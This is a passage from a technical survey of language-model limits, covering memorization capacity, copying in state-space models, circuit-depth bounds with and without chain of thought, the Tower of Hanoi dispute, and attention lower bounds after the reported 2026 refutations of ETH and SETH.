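Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a model predicted these details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, storing the million biographies would take about 27 million parameters. The result fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

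Useless data reduced storage more. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored one twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to one half. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web domain name could serve as such a marker.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization by training models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it has memorized the other 9. The researchers added up the memorized bits and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from bfloat16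 to FP32 doubled the memory each parameter used but raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

This is almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps partly because the biography models had to extract facts from sentences with changing wording, while the random strings were always the same. Repetition may also matter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 36,000 strings, and the training schedule would have presented each string in a set that size about 57,000 times. Both capacity estimates are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best weights.

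At either rate, a large model can store only a small part of its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and about seven terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of the text's size on disk. Compressing the text would make that share several times larger, but most of the text still wouldn't fit.

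*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range for a model's storage capacity. When a developer has not disclosed a model's size, the paper uses this range to estimate it from the number of facts the model can recall.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argued in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) that earlier studies had underestimated transformers' capacity by training them too briefly and tuning their settings too little. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France", presented each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that recalled them all. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width (the length of the vector for each token) grew only logarithmically.

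This is consistent with the limit of b bits per parameter, because the width doesn't account for most of the model's storage. The model also has a table with one vector for every entity and relation, and in these experiments the table grew with the number of facts. For example, a one-layer model of width 16 has 3,312 parameters outside the table, and in FP32 those parameters can hold at most about 106,000 bits. If each of 49,920 facts has 10,000 possible answers, the facts contain about 663,000 bits in total, so most of that information would have to be in the table.

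Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem that a transformer can memorize N labels with only about √N parameters. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so the roughly one thousand parameters in the theorem could hold them only if each had about a thousand bits of precision.

### Copying and recall in use

Recurrent networks and their modern relatives, state-space models such as Mamba, compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. Suppose this state has S bits and the model must repeat a string of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. When the model has finished reading, its state has one of at most 2^S values. If it always picks the most probable token, the state determines everything it writes, so it can produce at most 2^S different outputs. There are V^L possible strings, so copying all of them correctly requires

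S ≥ L · log₂ V.

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a state of a million bits can hold at most about 59,000 random tokens. Each additional token divides the highest possible probability of copying the whole sequence correctly by 131,072.

Attention avoids this limit because it keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. In *Repeat After Me*, Samy Jelassi and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original and outputting the token that came next. The method fails only if a short sequence occurs twice in the original. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance that some six-letter sequence repeats is about 0.16%.

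In one set of experiments, transformers needed far fewer examples than Mamba to learn to copy strings, and were better at copying strings longer than those in training. Among pretrained models, a transformer with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding numbers in long phone books.

The counting argument does not explain that last result. The larger Mamba model's state contains about 5.2 million numbers, or 84 million bits at 16 bits each. That is enough in principle for over five million tokens, while the transformer's context window was only 2,048 tokens. Mamba had enough room for the phone book but had not learned to store it in a way that allowed reliable lookup.

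Transformers also recall less than their memory would allow. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measures how many bindings, such as which object belongs to which person, a model can track within a prompt. Across eleven small models, the number of bindings at which recall fell to half grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so a model ten times as large could track about 6.6 times as many. OPT-1.3B, an older transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, reached a limit at about 38 bindings, even though its attention can access every token in the prompt.

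Keeping every token takes a lot of memory. A typical model with 32 layers might store 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value at each layer. At 16 bits per number, that is about a million bits per token, though the token itself carries only 17 bits. A text of a million tokens takes up 131 gigabytes, and attention also needs time to search it.

Many developers now combine the two designs in hybrid models, which have mostly fixed-state layers and a few attention layers. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with four attention layers out of 56. It scored an average of 2.65 points higher than a comparable transformer on 12 standard tasks, and it could look up phone numbers that a pure state-space model could not. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also combines Mamba and attention layers. Moonshot's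 Kimi Linear (2025) has three fixed-state layers for every attention layer, which cuts the memory for keys and values by up to 75%. In the example above, a 75% cut would still leave about 33 gigabytes for a million tokens, and the amount would keep growing with the text.

For some kinds of recall, whether a fixed-size state is enough depends on when the model gets the question. If a model reads a phone book of 1,000 random ten-digit numbers and must then be able to recall any of them, it must store at least 33,000 bits. If it gets the name first, or can reread the phone book afterward, it only has to remember that name and copy one number.

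## How many steps in sequence a model can take

When each step of a task needs the result of the step before it, a computer isn't helped much by extra memory to hold more at once or extra processors to do more at once.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but with enough adders working in parallel it takes only ten rounds, because the first round can add 512 pairs, the second 256 pairs, and so on. The number of additions is the total work, and the number of rounds is the depth, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Repeated squaring seems to have no such shortcut. Each round squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by some N, and the next round does the same to that remainder. If N is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows how to get the result of 1,024 squarings in far fewer than 1,024 rounds, however many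 processors they have.

The number of layers in a transformer sets the depth of one pass, regardless of the text's length. A wider model does more in each layer but has the same depth, which is why one pass of a log-precision transformer stays inside TC0.

### Composing permutations of five objects

The task is to start with a row of five objects, A B C D E, and find the row that results from following n instructions for rearranging it. The instruction 23145 means that the new row consists of the objects now in places 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5, in that order, so the row becomes B C A D E. The instruction 21354 then turns it into C B A E D. Following the same two instructions in the opposite order gives A C B E D.

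A program that applies the n instructions one at a time takes n steps and needs very little memory, since five objects can be arranged in only 120 ways. Merging neighbouring instructions is faster. For example, 23145 followed by 21354 is the same as the single instruction 32154. If all the pairs are merged at once, each round halves the number of instructions, so 1,024 become one after ten rounds. This puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with polynomially many two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains TC0. Threshold gates can add n numbers at a fixed depth, but nobody has found a similar way to combine n permutations of five objects.

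In 1986 David Barrington proved that the task is NC1-complete, so every problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of such permutations. The translation depends on computing AND with two rearrangements, s and t, that don't commute. To test whether bits x and y are both 1, the list is "s, t, undo s, undo t", but s and its undoing are left out if x is 0, and t and its undoing are left out if y is 0. If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel and the row ends as it began. If both are 1, the row changes, and that change can serve as the s or t of a larger test. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long. Ten levels of two-input gates can combine 1,024 input bits and need about a million permutations, which is the square of the number of bits and therefore still polynomial.

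This nesting can go on indefinitely only with five or more objects. With four or fewer, it fails after a few levels because the resulting permutations leave every object in place. TC0 circuits can compose permutations of four or fewer objects.

A fixed-depth threshold circuit for the five-object task would therefore solve every problem in NC1. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no such circuit exists, and no log-precision transformer can compose these lists correctly in one pass at every length. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 ≠ NC1, but nobody has proved it.

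Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on the task with an endless supply of random lists. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. With written steps, the models solved it. One might suspect that the worked steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from. So the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate rows as extra labels, without letting them read those rows back. That was not enough. (Worked steps can help learning too: *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a better learning guarantee for parity when they are present.)

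The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 gives only a worst-case bound by itself, so a shallow model might still get most lists right. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger result for A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. If the conjecture holds, a fixed-depth circuit does no better than guessing on long enough random lists of these permutations. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers without written steps, and these did well on short lists but fell to chance on longer ones. Models with more layers handled longer lists before falling to chance.

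### What written steps add

Every token of a chain of thought becomes input for another pass through all the layers. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 100,000 layer computations in sequence. On the permutation task, it can write down the row's new order after each instruction, so each pass only has to make one small rearrangement.

How much written steps add to what a model can compute depends on how their number grows with the input length n. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) derived most of the results in the table below for log-precision transformers. Li and colleagues tightened the result in the first row.

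| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, including permutation composition, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A chain of log n tokens doesn't let a model compute anything outside TC0, because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, there are 1,024 chains of ten tokens. The circuit checks them all, picks the one the model would have written and outputs its answer. Doing this for chains of n tokens would take exponentially many gates.

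A transformer with a chain of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. It can solve all of them because it can imitate any Turing machine by writing one token per step. It is limited to P because an ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time. Writing t tokens after an input of length n takes on the order of (n + t)² comparisons, each on short numbers, which is polynomial in n if t is. So if P ≠ NP, no chain of polynomial length is enough for an NP-hard problem.

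### Storing one machine step in each token

A Turing machine's tape can grow longer than any vector in the transformer could hold, so Merrill and Sabharwal's construction doesn't store the tape. Each written token records only one step: the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer works out what it needs to know about the tape from these tokens.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0 of a blank tape and the tokens so far are "wrote 1, moved right", "wrote 0, moved right" and "wrote 1, moved left". To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer

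1. adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1, and finds that the head is at cell 1;
2. looks for the latest earlier step that began at cell 1, which is the second;
3. reads off the symbol written in that step, a 0.

If no earlier step began at the cell, the cell is blank. The last token gives the machine's state. A small network then looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's instruction table, and the transformer writes the next token.

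Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the addition. After three moves, the head is at cell 1 and the average move is 1/3. The head was last at cell 1 just before the second step, when the average was 1. To make these comparable, the transformer pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of moves, which gives (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1). Scaled to length one, both pairs become (0.707, 0.707). A head at cell 2 after two moves gives (1, 1/2), which scales to (0.894, 0.447). Two scaled pairs are equal if and only if the cells are the same, so attention can find the right step by comparing them.

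The proof assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly generalized version of the scaling operation that real transformers use. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a transformer able to do all this will not necessarily learn to do it.

Li and colleagues use a different record, in which each token is the output of one logic gate. Take the circuit "x₂ AND NOT x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate, reads it back, and writes 1 for the AND gate. The vectors that mark each position store the list of gates and their connections. T tokens can therefore evaluate any circuit with T gates, even at fixed precision. The vectors can hold a different circuit for every input length, and no program has to be able to generate them, so chains of polynomial length in this construction can also solve some problems outside P.

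### Padding, loops and recurrence

Padding a text with blank tokens adds no sequential steps, because the model processes them all in the same pass and none can use another's result. This is why log-precision transformers with padding stay within TC0. Running a model a fixed number of times doesn't help either. A majority vote among 1,000 answers, each produced in one pass, can still be computed by a circuit of fixed depth.

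He and colleagues tested this by having trained models write their chains, then replacing the chains with filler, which reduced accuracy on the A5 task to chance. They also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences in the chains did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chains. The mathematics results are weaker evidence about depth because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those problems. They show that these models depend on their chains, but another model might still solve the same problems in one pass.

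A looped transformer gains depth by sending its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing any output. Svete and colleagues proved that with padding, log precision and about log n loops, such models solve exactly the problems in TC1, which is like TC0 but with circuit depth proportional to log n. TC1 contains NC1, so these models can solve the five-object task. A million permutations then take on the order of 20 loops, compared with a million written tokens.

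If the number of loops can grow as any fixed power of log n, looped models can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. It is not known whether NC includes all of P. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit, for example, is in P but probably not in NC. For any problem outside NC, this many loops cannot replace a long chain of thought.

A model can also combine loops with written steps. The construction in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) runs the block L times per token and needs only 1/L as many written tokens for the same amount of serial work. The result does not show that training would produce such a computation.

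A recurrent network takes one sequential step per input item, so it processes a list of n permutations of five items in n steps, and 120 distinct states are enough to track the result. However, training has to go through the text in order. State-space models such as Mamba restrict the update so that many positions can be processed in parallel, but this gives up some of the advantage of taking steps in sequence. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that certain state-space designs can handle parity, but that it is unclear whether this extends to harder tasks.

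### How short a chain can be

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers try to shorten them. Amiri and colleagues proved that for some tasks the chain can only be shortened so far. In their model of a transformer, each attention operation copies from a single position. Computing the parity of n input bits then takes a chain whose length is at least proportional to n. The same bound holds for finding the middle digit of a product, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

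The proof for parity works by fixing some of the input bits. Suppose there are 10,000. If a well-chosen 1,000 are fixed, the model attends mostly to those, and each token it writes can depend on only a few of the other 9,000, say 20. A chain of 100 tokens then depends on at most 2,000 more bits. Fixing those as well determines every token, including the answer. But 7,000 bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity without changing the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some inputs. The limit of 20 varies between models but doesn't grow with the number of input bits, so a chain that grows more slowly than the input must eventually be too short to compute parity.

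Replacing the chain with dots is far worse in this model, since parity would then need a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in n. In experiments with inputs of up to 500 bits, transformers learned parity from chains that recorded the running parity at every bit, or at only every second or third bit, but failed with sparser chains.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different idealization. While the model produces one token, information from before any given point in the text can pass beyond that point only as a summary of a fixed number of bits, plus a fixed number of individual tokens. Under this restriction, deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s and solving the path problem both take a chain of thought proportional to the length of the input. Parity becomes easy, because the summary needs only one bit.

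The two models thus differ on parity, and a log-precision transformer differs from both. It can decide a majority vote in one pass by averaging over the whole input, and parity is in TC0. So these bounds hold without any conjecture about circuits, but they may not apply to a real model, whose attention might combine many positions better or worse than in the idealized models.

Tests on real models fit the bounds fairly well. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on their tasks was roughly proportional to the input length, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Accuracy fell sharply when the token budget was too small. However, the number of tokens a model writes is only an upper limit on the number it needs, and both models wrote considerably more than the theory requires.

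Chain length need not always grow with the input. If each entry in a table points to the next one to visit, a model that follows the pointers needs about one token per jump. Ten jumps take about ten tokens, even if the table has a million entries.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a group at Apple published what many readers took as proof that reasoning models cannot carry out long sequences of steps. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

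- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too.
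- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts per size and up to 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Claude solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks (31 moves), but from eight disks (255 moves) almost none of the solutions it tried while reasoning were correct. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

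Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to how the tests were set up. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study scored the models as failing those cases. In the Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or roughly 328,000 tokens. In a small number of trials, Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, and the models almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

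The output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to cut long answers short. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This probably accounts for some of the failures. It is a weaker explanation for the failures on River Crossing, where the answer has only 11 moves, and for the finding that Claude's first wrong move came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

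A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the results either. If a model gets a 31-move solution right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get a 255-move solution right about 78% of the time.

The limit on sequential depth predicts none of this. Tower of Hanoi has a long answer but needs very little depth, because each move can be determined from its number alone. The number of zeros at the end of the move number in binary shows which disk to pick up. Move 12 is 1100, which ends in two zeros, so it moves the third-smallest disk. A model that writes down its moves also gets a new pass for each one. These models could therefore have represented the solution, but they lacked a reliable learned procedure for carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing was harder because examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web.

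Both papers tested models from the first half of 2025, so the sizes at which those models failed are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the 15-disk solution is still just as long. Writing it out at 100 tokens a second would take about 55 minutes, while a program can compute it in a fraction of a second. For a task whose steps can't be done in parallel, such as repeated squaring, running code doesn't remove any steps, but each one takes far less time than writing a token.

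## Time bounds for attention, and the hypotheses they rest on

Attention takes few sequential steps but a lot of total work. It compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows as the square of the text's length n, and doubling the length quadruples the work.

For n = one million tokens, one attention operation makes half a trillion comparisons. With vectors of 128 numbers, that takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ multiplications and additions, or a quarter of a second on a chip that does 10¹⁵ a second. A large model has hundreds or thousands of these operations. The input is only three lists of n vectors, so a method that got the same output without making every comparison could in principle take time proportional to n.

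### Small scores are easy and large scores are hard

Attention compares a query q with a key k by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the score q·k. The key's weight in the average is e^(q·k) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all keys.

Suppose the vectors have one entry each and the weight were 1 + qk instead of e^(qk). The weighted sum of the values v₁, v₂, … would then be

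Σ(1 + qkⱼ)vⱼ = Σvⱼ + q · Σkⱼvⱼ.

Neither total on the right depends on q, so a program can compute both once and reuse them for every query. The whole computation takes on the order of n steps. The same method works for any polynomial, with one stored total per term.

A polynomial can also approximate e^x, but the degree it needs depends on how large x gets. The standard series for e^x is accurate to within 1% at degree 5 for scores between −1 and 1, but it needs degree 37 for scores between −10 and 10. If the vectors have ten entries, degree 5 requires 3,003 stored totals and degree 37 requires about 5.2 billion. With a million tokens, making all the comparisons would be quicker than using the degree 37 polynomial.

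Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, proved that this difficulty extends beyond polynomials. They consider vectors with about log n entries, none larger than B in absolute value, and divide each score by the number of entries. If B grows more slowly than √log n, their polynomial method approximates attention in close to n steps. If B is a large enough constant times √log n, no method can do so in n to any fixed power below 2 steps, provided that a hypothesis called SETH is true. For a million tokens, √log n is about 3.7, but this figure can't serve as a practical cut-off because the constants are unspecified.

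Their lower bound ruled out only methods with extremely small error. With the constants in the proof, the permitted error is below n^−82, which is 10^−246 for 1,000 tokens. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in September, in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. They proved that, under SETH, no method with a running time of n^1.99 can guarantee a smaller error on every input. Even if the keys are prepared in advance, each new query would still take close to n steps.

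These are worst-case bounds, so they don't rule out fast methods that do well on typical text. Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that such methods must exploit some structure in their inputs.

### Comparing documents

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, ask what a faster replacement for attention could not do. They represent each document as a vector recording which key words it contains. With the key words "apple", "tree", "computer" and "ten", the sentence "There are ten apples on the apple tree" becomes 1101. The similarity of two documents is the number of key words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their key-word counts.

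Under SETH, finding the least similar pair among n documents takes close to n² steps once the number of key words is a large enough multiple of log n. A model that runs in n^1.99 steps must therefore fail on some large collections, whether it is a state-space model such as Mamba or a transformer with approximate attention. A single attention unit, with a small network before and after it, can detect whether any pair falls below a given similarity. Alman and Yu proved analogous results for finding the most similar pair.

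The theorem is about total running time, so it doesn't apply to a Mamba model that writes a chain of thought of n² tokens. It also has little bearing on ordinary document collections. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, which a short program can check in a fraction of a second.

### From a formula to an attention problem

Two documents with no key words in common have orthogonal vectors, meaning no position has a 1 in both. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n 0/1 vectors each, whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to some vector in the second. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis states that no method solves this problem in n^c steps for any fixed c below 2, once the vectors are long enough compared with log n.

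The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong version (SETH), both from 1999, concern k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most k literals (variables or their negations) per clause can be satisfied. Under ETH, 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. Under SETH, the time needed for k-SAT approaches the 2ⁿ of exhaustive search as k grows.

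To see how SETH supports the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, return to the formula

(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃)

and split the variables into two groups, x₁ and the pair x₂, x₃. Each way of setting a group gives a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already makes that clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Setting x₁ true gives 011 and setting it false gives 100. The settings of x₂ and x₃ give 000 (both true), 010 (only x₂ true), 001 (only x₃ true) and 100 (both false).

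Two settings together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, because then, for each clause, at least one of the vectors has a 0. The vector 011 is orthogonal to 000 and 100, and 100 is orthogonal to 000, 010 and 001. These five pairs are the formula's satisfying assignments.

A formula with 2r variables gives two lists of 2^r vectors. A method that took N^1.9 steps on lists of N vectors would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(1.9r) steps instead of 2^(2r), for every k, and that would contradict SETH. (A standard preliminary step limits the number of clauses, which keeps the vectors short.)

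Attention can then test for an orthogonal pair. The first list supplies the queries and the second the keys, with the queries scaled so that each shared 1 divides a key's weight by n², which is 16 for these four keys. Each of these keys has the value 1. An extra key of all zeros has the value 0 and always gets weight 1. For the query 011, the keys 000, 010, 001 and 100 get weights 1, 1/16, 1/16 and 1, so the output is 2.125/3.125 = 0.68. If every key in the list shared a 1 with the query, the four weights would add up to at most 1/4 and the output would be at most 0.2. An orthogonal key raises the output to at least 0.5, so even rough outputs are enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

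This simple version needs entries larger than √log n, because a single shared 1 has to make a detectable difference. Alman and Song reach their threshold by starting instead from a nearest-neighbour problem, in which the right pair stands out by a fixed fraction of the vectors' length.

### October 2026

In October 2026, AI systems found algorithms that refuted ETH, SETH and two other hypotheses on which researchers had based many lower bounds.

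The first two hypotheses to be refuted concerned much easier problems than satisfiability. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes n³ steps. The hypotheses were that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

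Researchers had earlier reduced 3SUM and APSP to finding triangles in sparse networks, as evidence that finding triangles was hard. The new algorithm finds triangles quickly in the kind of network these reductions produce, so the reductions now give faster methods for both problems. The algorithm speeds up every famous problem the paper lists except satisfiability and orthogonal vectors.

The refutation of ETH and SETH followed within weeks. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI posted a preprint by its own model on 17 October and announced the result on the 26th. For any fixed k, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables in

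2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". If that constant were 1, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables, 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.16n for 10¹⁰⁰⁰. It eventually falls below δn for every fixed δ, which refutes ETH. Since this is true for every k, it refutes SETH too.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with an example that readers can check by hand. The formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃) has five satisfying assignments. Its clauses share x₂, so multiplying the clauses' separate solution counts gives the wrong answer. The method therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T is an adjustable number. It scores "a OR b" as a + b − ab, multiplies the two clauses' scores for each of the eight assignments, and adds up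 the products. The total is 5 − 2T.

At T = 1, the second clause becomes "x₃ OR x₃". The formula then splits into two independent parts, which have 3 solutions and 1 solution, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T, with slope −2, so the true count, at T = 0, is 3 + 2 = 5. For a large formula, the total is a high-degree polynomial in T, and the method reconstructs it from several values of T at which the formula nearly splits.

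None of this makes it faster to solve any formula that a computer could store. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the faster of its two methods is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For the other method, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with few clauses per variable, the running time proved for the faster method drops below 2ⁿ only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

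vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, describes most of the recent AI-found algorithms, though not all, as "galactic", meaning that they pay off only at sizes nobody will ever use. The new 3SUM method has this problem even if one ignores its constants, because n^1.9992 is half of n² only when n reaches 2^1250, or about 10³⁷⁶. Later algorithms may have much lower thresholds, since these figures describe particular methods and not the problems themselves.

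### What still supports the attention bounds

SETH implies the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which implies that attention takes close to n² steps. SETH has been refuted, but the proof that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis implies the bound on attention still holds. The new satisfiability algorithms do not speed up the search for orthogonal vectors, because the reduction converts formulas into pairs of vector lists, and not every pair of lists comes from a formula.

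Chukhin (2026) confirms in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is still open. The orthogonal vectors problem is easy when the vectors are short. *Faster Algorithms for k-Orthogonal Vectors* (Dürr, Kipouridis and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that takes about 1.16^d · n steps for n vectors of length d. For a million vectors, that is fewer than n² steps up to a length of about 93. For vectors of length c·log n, the exponent of n in the best known running time is below 2 but approaches 2 as c grows.

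| Hypothesis | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT takes 2^(δn) steps for some δ > 0 | refuted |
| SETH | k-SAT takes close to 2ⁿ steps for large k | refuted |
| 3SUM | exponent 2 is optimal | refuted (1.9992) |
| APSP | exponent 3 is optimal | refuted (2.9995) |
| Orthogonal vectors | exponent 2 is optimal for long enough vectors | open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | formulas of length L take more than 2^(L^0.99) steps, and likewise for any fixed power below 1 | open |

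Chukhin proved without any assumption that AC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, need close to n² gates for orthogonal vectors if the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. Ordinary programs are not restricted to fixed depth, so the main evidence for the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is still that people have tried for decades to find a faster algorithm and failed. The same was true of the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses until October. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another related hypothesis, which had also given some support to the hardness of orthogonal vectors.

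Some researchers are looking for a new hypothesis on which to base these bounds. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. The October theorems cover only formulas with a fixed clause length, so they do not settle that case.

For other problems, a much older assumption can replace ETH. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that no method solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

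Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many ETH-based bounds survive under this older hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. ETH implied that three-colouring a network of n points takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0. The older hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(n^0.99) steps, where the exponent is about 9,100 for n = 10,000. In general, if a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem of size n = s^b, the problem cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1/b − ε)) steps for any ε > 0. However, the new bounds are too coarse to separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, such as k and k log k.

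This does not restore the attention bounds, because a method for orthogonal vectors with exponent 1.5 would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.75n) steps, which refutes SETH but is far too slow to refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The claim that attention takes quadratic time should therefore now come with the condition "unless there is a faster way to find orthogonal vectors". That condition was always the more direct one, since a faster way to compute attention would also give a faster way to find orthogonal vectors.

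### Faster attention for very short vectors

The lower bounds need vectors whose length grows with n. For vectors of fixed length d, *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method with exponent 2 − 1/d that works even when the entries are large. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, November 2026) improves the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1) for d of at least 2, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down.

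| Vector length d | Exponent, Gupta and colleagues | Exponent, Huang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
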